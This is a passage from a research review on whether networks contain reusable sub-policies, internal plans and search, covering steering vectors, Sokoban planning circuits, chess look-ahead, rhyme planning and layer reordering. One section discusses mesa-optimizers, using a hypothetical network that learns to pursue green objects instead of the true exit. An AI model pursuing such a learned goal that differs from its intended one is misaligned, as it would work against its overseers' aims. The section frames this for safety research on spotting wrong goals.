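Alikhasi and Lelis (2024), in *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition*, also found useful sub-policies in networks that weren't trained to have them. They used small policy networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and otherwise output zero. Fixing some of these neurons as permanently on or off leaves a simpler policy.

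Each hidden neuron can be on, off or free to vary, so a network with $d$ hidden neurons has $3^d$ sub-policies. With 20 neurons, that is about 3.5 billion. Alikhasi and Lelis kept their networks small enough to examine every sub-policy. They turned each one into an option by running it in a loop for a fixed number of steps, then searched for a set of options that would make solutions to other training tasks easy to find by chance.

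The measure they used, the Levin loss, estimates how many steps an agent would need to take before it happened to produce a known solution. For an agent that chooses at random, it is

$$L = T\,(A+K)^{M},$$

where $T$ is the length of the solution, $A$ the number of basic actions, $K$ the number of options and $M$ the number of decisions. An extra option gives the agent more to choose from at each decision, but it can reduce the number of decisions. In one example, options reduced 39 decisions to 10. With three basic actions and no options, the chance of guessing all 39 is about one in four billion billion. If the agent had one option as well, the chance of guessing the ten decisions would be about one in a million.

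Alikhasi and Lelis tested the options from small one-wall grids in a larger world with four rooms. When the start and the goal were in rooms that did not adjoin, only the agent with these options learned the best route. Options made from whole policies worked less well, so cutting the networks into parts helped.

The method is less informative about how the original networks worked. A sub-policy with one neuron fixed as "on" also runs in situations where that neuron would normally be off, so it may do things that the original network never did, much as a mask can create a function that a network did not learn. Selection was again added from outside the original network, since a search program chose the options and a new learning agent decided when to use them. Kobayashi and colleagues make a better case that the network itself had developed sub-policies, because their controllers act on a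 complete network whose representations already tracked the subgoals.

### When to check, backtrack or set a subgoal

In language models, the nearest equivalent of these behaviours may be steps in written reasoning, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked whether training a model to reason at length teaches it these steps or only when to take them. They compared nine thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, with the base models they came from.

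They sorted the sentences in each thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, using a small sparse autoencoder on its activations. For each category, they trained a vector to push the base model towards that kind of step. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the thinking model processes the same text. Where the two models predict different next tokens, the thinking model's activations determine the category, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model.

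They measured how much of the difference in accuracy between the two original models the hybrid recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{thinking} - \text{base}}.$$

For example, one base model scored 61.1% on a set of mathematics problems, the thinking model scored 95.8%, and the hybrid scored 81.8%, recovering about 60% of the difference. On average, hybrids recovered roughly 76% of the difference when the thinking model was trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it was trained to imitate another model's reasoning. The fairest comparison is between three thinking models with the same 32-billion-parameter base.

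| Thinking model | Training | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH500) | Further mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill | imitation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ | imitation, then reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

For the models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid changed only about 5 to 12% of tokens. A handful of vectors could not contain the answers to hundreds of problems, so the base model must have supplied much of what was needed to solve them. The choice of vector also mattered. In tests on two of these models, choosing categories at random reduced recovery from about 77% to 20–28%, and using random directions made the hybrid perform worse than the base model.

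Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use procedures it already has, while imitation also changes the procedures. This fits the earlier experiment in which a model quickly learned whether to work forwards or backwards. The conclusion about imitation is less secure because, as they acknowledge, low recovery could also mean that the method failed to find good vectors for the imitation-trained models.

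The hybrid's selection is added to the base model but comes from inside the thinking model, so it is better evidence of native selection than a purpose-built controller. However, the thinking model supplies more than a choice of category, because its predictions also show where the base model is about to depart from the thinking model's reasoning. The thinking model also may not use these categories to choose its own next step. Swapping its signal for "check the result" with its signal for "set a subgoal" would test whether it does.

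### A library of corrections

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions*, collect steering vectors from a model's own successes and failures. Their method, STIR, has the model attempt each training problem several times and scores each attempt for being correct and short. At paragraph breaks, it compares the average internal state of good attempts, $\mu^+$, with that of bad ones, $\mu^-$. The difference,

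$$v = \mu^+ - \mu^-,$$

becomes a possible correction for states that resemble $\mu^-$. A selection step then keeps a small and varied set of these corrections.

When the model works on a new problem, STIR looks up corrections for similar states and tries the best candidates for a few tokens. It favors those that raise the model's confidence and have worked well before. The library also stores states from good attempts, so that STIR can avoid intervening when the model's reasoning seems to be going well. Across four models and six problem sets, average accuracy rose by 1.9 to 7.5%, while the number of tokens fell by up to 35%.

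STIR's edits resemble the metacontroller's in timing but differ in what they do. In the grid, a controller makes the network pursue a recognisable subgoal until the agent reaches it. A correction in STIR moves the model from a state common in failed attempts towards one common in successful attempts, and it might combine several operations or just make the writing more concise. Better scores do not show that a correction has the same effect in every problem. A separate program looks up, tries and applies the corrections, so selection is an addition to the model.

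### "Internal policies" that last for one token

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) claim in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* that a language model "secretly contains internal policies". They convert each layer's residual stream into next-token probabilities, much as the logit lens does, and call these probabilities the layer's "policy". These policies all concern the same token, and none has a starting condition or a stopping point, so they are not sub-policies that a model could chain over time.

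Tan and colleagues' training method shows that reinforcement learning can usefully target an intermediate layer. In a model with 4 billion parameters and 36 layers, they first rewarded good predictions at layer 6 for 30 training steps and then trained the model in the usual way. Its average score on four mathematics tests was 58.5%, compared with 55.1% for ordinary training throughout. When the layer 6 stage lasted 50 steps, the final score was 42.1%, and at 70 steps it was 9.9%, so they recommend keeping this stage short. The gain may come from better features in the early layers, and it doesn't require the model to have separate procedures.

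### From the grid to language

Kobayashi and colleagues describe reasoning in language models as a particularly promising next use for internal reinforcement learning. It would differ considerably from the grid, where every task consists of the same four subgoals and the researchers can check each switch against the true one. Written reasoning has no agreed list of subgoals, and one sentence may serve several purposes. It may also be hard to find enough clean examples, which the metacontroller needed even in a simple environment. A convincing result would have to show that the same code produces the same kind of step in different subject areas, and that new sequences of codes solve problems that ordinary sampling almost never does.

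Other methods for language models control behaviour over time through text. *MetaCtrl* (2026) pauses a model's reasoning at the end of paragraphs, and a separate controller either lets it continue or prompts it to be more concise, move towards the solution or finish. The selection among these four options is added to the model and does not require it to have any particular internal parts.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) uses written subgoals for agents that operate software tools. A subgoal should stay in place for several tool calls and change only when it is complete or no longer suitable, so the decision to keep or replace it plays the same role as $\beta_t$. One language model can write the decision, the subgoal and the actions in turn. Selection would then be native, but it would happen in text the model reads back,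 and the reusable parts might just be familiar instructions. Networks that learn to play the puzzle game Sokoban are a better place to look for native selection in internal activations, because they have to plan their moves without a written subgoal or an added controller.

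## Planning and search inside a network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one push into the wrong corner can make the level impossible. A good player therefore plans a long series of pushes before making the first. A network that does this in its activations may already contain a mechanism for choosing what comes next, which Kobayashi and colleagues had to add with their metacontroller.

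### Plans, search and reflexes

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network represents a plan causally if a simple probe can read those actions from its activations, and if editing the activations changes the network's actions to match. To search, the network must also generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate where they would lead, and select the one with the highest value.

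A learned reflex involves neither a stored plan nor search. After training on many similar positions, a network may go straight from a position to a good move, which can look like planning from the outside. Suppose a box can reach its target by going left or right around a pillar. With a reflex, the network would represent only the next push. With a stored plan, it would represent the whole left-hand route, and an experimenter could replace it with the right-hand one. With search, it would represent both routes at once with a rating for each, and raising one route's rating would make the network take it. Search would therefore be the clearest case of native selection.

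### A network that plays Sokoban

The network in these experiments uses a design that Guez and colleagues published in 2019 and has only 1.29 million parameters. Its three recurrent layers run three times before each move, and its internal state carries over to the next move. It learned by reinforcement learning on 10-by-10 levels with four boxes, without a separate program for trying out moves. It received 1 point for each box it put on a target and 10 for finishing a level, and lost 0.1 for every step.

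The network solves more levels when it gets extra thinking steps, in which the experimenters show it the same position again and ignore the move it proposes. Six thinking steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%, with larger gains on levels with longer solutions. On levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't get them. These results are hard to explain if the network only has a fixed reflex for each position.

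Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict, for each square, which way a box there would next move. It correctly predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. To test whether the network uses this information, they made the smallest change to the activations $h$ that would raise the probe's reading to a chosen value $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p),$$

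where $p$ is the probe's direction. If the reading is 12 and $\alpha$ is 30, the edit adds exactly 18 to the reading.

These edits changed the agent's action as intended 49.3% of the time. The success rate was 82.5% under a looser criterion, which required only that at least one of the three alternative directions worked without creating an obvious dead end. A probe for the player's own path was also fairly accurate, but edits based on it worked only 7.1% of the time, so the plan seems to consist mainly of box movements. When the experimenters stopped forcing a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

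The agent also tends to walk in circles without touching a box, although every step lowers its score. Most of these loops begin in the first five steps, when the plan is still poor, and the plan improves about 60% faster during them than at comparable moments elsewhere. Giving the agent six thinking steps before it moved removed about 75% of the early loops. When the experimenters replaced loops with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The network had apparently learned to give itself more time to plan by walking in circles. This is a form of control over how long a computation runs, though it works through the agent's movements rather than an internal switch.

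Taufeeque and colleagues did not find that the network represents two plans at the same time or attaches a value to each. They concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search explicitly.

### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later traced more of the algorithm in the weights. The network has 96 channels, each of which is a grid with one number per square, and the study identified 59 of them as path channels. In a "right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier moves reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels erased.

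The network builds a route in four stages:

1. It activates path channels next to the boxes and targets.
2. Small sets of weights, called plan extension kernels, lengthen these segments forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for continuing straight are stronger than those for turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels carry these back along a blocked route, which removes its last few steps and lets another route emerge.
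4. Where two routes would send a box in different directions from the same square, each direction suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

To test the last stage, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box could go right and then down, or down and then right. Both routes were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "right" and "down" channels, both routes stayed active. The network therefore represents alternatives and chooses between them, which the 2024 study had not been able to show.

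It is less clear that the network evaluates the routes. Each step lowers the reward by 0.1 points, but longer routes do not have weaker activations. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The process resembles a race between partial routes more than a comparison of their predicted rewards. It counts as search only if "evaluating" a route includes checking whether it connects and whether something blocks it.

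The network can also store a plan until it is needed. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second box's direction while the first box moves. Once the square is clear, a short-term channel holds that direction instead. The competition between directions doesn't involve the long-term channels, so a plan for later doesn't interfere with the current one.

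These mechanisms come close to combining reuse, chaining and selection in one network without an added controller. The same kernels extend every route, each extension starts from the result of the last, and competition determines the direction. But the architecture applies the same weights to every square, so the network did not have to learn that form of reuse. The reusable steps are also much smaller than a sub-policy such as "walk to the red square".

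The kernels can work beyond the training levels. After the researchers multiplied the kernels' strength by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level. The main analysis covers one network, but Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kernels and competition in four others. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found signs of a plan that improves step by step even in a single-layer version that runs nine times per move.

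### When the learned goal differs from the reward

The Sokoban researchers are also concerned about safety, because a network that plans towards a goal may have learned a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues coined the term mesa-optimizer for an AI system that pursues a learned goal through internal reasoning. For example, if the exit is green in every training maze, a network might learn to plan routes to green objects. In a new maze, it could then skilfully find its way to a green object that isn't the exit.

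Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their network is a real mesa-optimizer, because it has an internal planning process and something like a learned measure of value. That measure leaves out the reward's penalty for each step, a difference they call benign. Whether the label fits depends on whether competition between routes counts as optimising. Researchers can use the network to practise identifying the goal of a small planner, which may help them notice and correct a wrong goal in a more capable one.

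### Looking ahead in chess

The Sokoban network can revise its plan over many moves, but a chess network that chooses a move in one forward pass has much less time to plan. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero on puzzles selected to have a single best line of play and to be hard to judge without considering later moves.

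Jenner and colleagues found that the network represented future moves of the correct line. Replacing activations at the squares where later moves would end had an unusually large effect on the network's first move. Disabling particular attention heads provided further evidence. They did not work out the algorithm or test whether the network compares several lines, so their results are evidence of look-ahead but not of search.

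*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to board states up to seven moves ahead and found evidence that the network considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead depends strongly on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that learned preferences about which moves are usually good can override look-ahead, so a network can play a different move even when its look-ahead is correct.

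### Rhymes chosen in advance

Writing a rhyming couplet is a similar problem for a language model. It can improvise, choosing the rhyme only at the end of the second line, or it can choose a word early and write towards it. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), their clearest evidence comes from suppressing the features for the planned word and adding features for another. This edit changed the completion only when applied at the line break before the second line, several tokens before the rhyme. If the model had been improvising, an edit that early should have had no effect.

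Hanna and Ameisen repeated this kind of test on open models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). They looked for features that represent a rhyming sound rather than a single word. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the original sound's features by −3 and a different sound's features by 7. The new sound then determined the rhyme in the larger models (8 to 14 billion parameters).

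A complete plan should also influence the words that lead up to the rhyme. A model that plans to end on "moon", for example, might mention the night earlier in the line so that "moon" fits. Hanna and Ameisen took the words that a model had written under the edit and let it finish the line without the edit. The model returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. With the edit active, the new rhyme was equally likely whether the model continued from words written with the edit or without it. The planned sound affected the ending but seems to have done little to shape the words before it.

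*What's the plan?* (2026) found a clearer effect on earlier words in simple questions. A model that is about to answer "eye" has to write "an" first, while a noun that begins with a consonant needs "a". In all 23 models tested, steering the model towards a noun that begins with a consonant made it write "a" more often and "an" less often. This is good evidence that the models prepare for the noun, but only one word ahead. The steering vector may also have carried information about the article itself, since it came from questions whose answers needed that article.

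The same study found that an edit at the last word of the first line could change the rhyme in every model, while an edit at the line break worked only in some. Therefore, not every model stores its plan at the line break, the position that mattered in Claude.

*Planning or Improvisation?* raises a stronger objection. It tested features in open models that make a model write a particular rhyme word. When these features were active throughout the second line, the added word came first in 1,540 of the 1,545 lines that contained it, and it never changed the rhyme. Such a feature makes the model write the word immediately rather than at the end of the line. A model could still store a plan in another form, and Hanna and Ameisen edited features for sounds instead of particular words. But finding a feature for a future rhyme word is not enough to show that a model has a plan.

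None of these edits demonstrates search. Replacing one rhyme with another shows that the model had stored a choice that affects its later output. To show search, an experimenter would have to find "moon" and "June" represented as competing endings, along with a signal that selects one of them.

### Keeping other continuations open

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked more directly for alternatives. They trained a network to compress a language model's internal states into a limited set of codes, then measured how much the codes from earlier in a text reveal about later ones. The measure is mutual information,

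$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

where $X$ is an earlier code and $Y$ a later one. If both codes have two equally likely values and always match, the mutual information is 1 bit. If they are unrelated, it is zero.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* found that planning depended on the task. When models produced sequences from an artificial grammar, their internal states contained little information about decisions beyond the near future, which suggests that the models mostly worked one step at a time. When models had to find a path, their earlier states contained substantial information about later steps and about correct paths they did not take. The paper found no consistent difference between models trained to predict one token and those trained to predict several at once.

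The unused paths may be a sign of search, since a network has to keep alternatives to compare them. But the measurements are correlations, and any model that encodes a map well will have information about several paths, whether or not it compares them. An experimenter could test for search by erasing an unused path from the activations and then blocking the chosen one. If the model had been keeping the erased path as an alternative, it should now be less able to switch to it.

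### Running the layers in another order

Search can also take place outside the network, with a program deciding which of the model's own layers to run. Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, treat the layers of a pretrained model as modules that a program can skip or repeat without changing any weights. Their method, CoLa, looks for a suitable sequence of layers for each question. It starts from the normal order and makes up to 200 trials, each of which skips or repeats blocks of one to four layers. The program chooses which sequence $P$ to develop next by the score

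$$\frac{Q(P)}{v(P)} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln V}{v(P)}} - \lambda\frac{|P|}{N}.$$

Here $Q(P)$ is the total reward for $P$ so far, $v(P)$ is the number of times the program has tried $P$, and $V$ is the total number of trials. The middle term favours sequences with few trials. The last term penalises long sequences, where $|P|$ is the number of layers run and $N$ is the number of layers in the model. The constants $c$ and $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms.

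Llama 3 8B Instruct's score rose from 76.0% to 95.8% on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and from 12.4% to 47.8% on the hardest of five levels of mathematics problems. However, the program is rewarded for finding the correct answer, so that answer must be available in advance. If each new order produced an independent random guess among four options, ten orders would include the right answer about 94% of the time. Real trials aren't independent, but it is suspicious that all six models reached exactly 95.8% on ARC-Easy from starting scores between 24.8% and 76.0%.

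Lucky guesses are much less likely to explain the gains in mathematics, where there are no options to choose from. But a model that produces many different answers will sometimes produce the right one, so the comparison needs a baseline that applies the same checker to 200 ordinary answers from the model.

The successor paper, *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), allows a fairer test because its small network, PoLar, predicts an order from the question without access to the answer. PoLar is trained on orders that an earlier search found for other questions. The table compares the two approaches on the easiest and hardest mathematics problems. The starting scores differ between columns, so the gains are only roughly comparable.

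| Model and difficulty | Normal order → best order found using the answer | Normal order → order predicted from the question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, easiest | 37.7% → 85.0% | 51.1% → 54.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, hardest | 25.8% → 57.5% | 26.1% → 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, easiest | 26.9% → 87.8% | 17.7% → 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, hardest | 1.3% → 41.8% | 1.5% → 7.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, easiest | 42.3% → 92.4% | 57.4% → 61.0% |
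| Qwen3 8B, hardest | 8.6% → 44.2% | 11.7% → 16.0% |

Most of the improvement disappears when the program cannot check the answer. Some improvement remains, and it is large for Qwen2.5 on the easiest problems. Li and colleagues also compared five predicted orders with five ordinary sampled answers, counting a problem as solved if any of the five was correct. Llama averaged 51.2% with the different orders and 43.8% with ordinary sampling. Changing the order therefore helps more than trying again, at least for a small number of tries.

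This is still weak evidence that layers are reusable modules. Because all layers share the residual stream, a model can often still work when a layer that makes only a small change is removed or repeated. This shows that layers share a common format, but not that each one does an identifiable job. The successful orders were also close to the normal one. Over two-thirds of the segments had at most two consecutive layers, most segments were repeated at most once, and long jumps were rare. Li and colleagues see this as a limit on how richly pretrained layers can combine.

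Other research suggests that tests of repeated layers need stricter baselines. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) point out that neither CoLa nor PoLar was compared with an identically trained model without the loop, or with other uses of the same amount of computation. If a model has $N$ layers and repeats $m$ of them, each token requires about $(N+m)/N$ times as much computation, so repeating 9 of 36 layers adds 25%. They trained pairs of models on the same data, with and without a repeated block. The block raised the average score of the 0.8-billion-parameter model from 44.2% to 48.3%, but the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models did not improve significantly.

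Even the small model's gain arose partly because the model often ran out of tokens before answering. A rule that stops the reasoning in time to answer raised the version without the loop from 44% to 54%. When both versions used the rule, the looped model still led by 57.3% to 54.8% for the same amount of computation.

These loops were the same for every question, so the experiment does not test whether choosing an order for each question helps. Swapping PoLar's predicted orders between questions would test this. If accuracy stayed the same, PoLar would have found orders that suit the model in general. If accuracy fell, the match between question and order would matter, and researchers could look for particular blocks that help with particular kinds of problem. This would still be added selection, because a separate network chooses the order before the language model begins.
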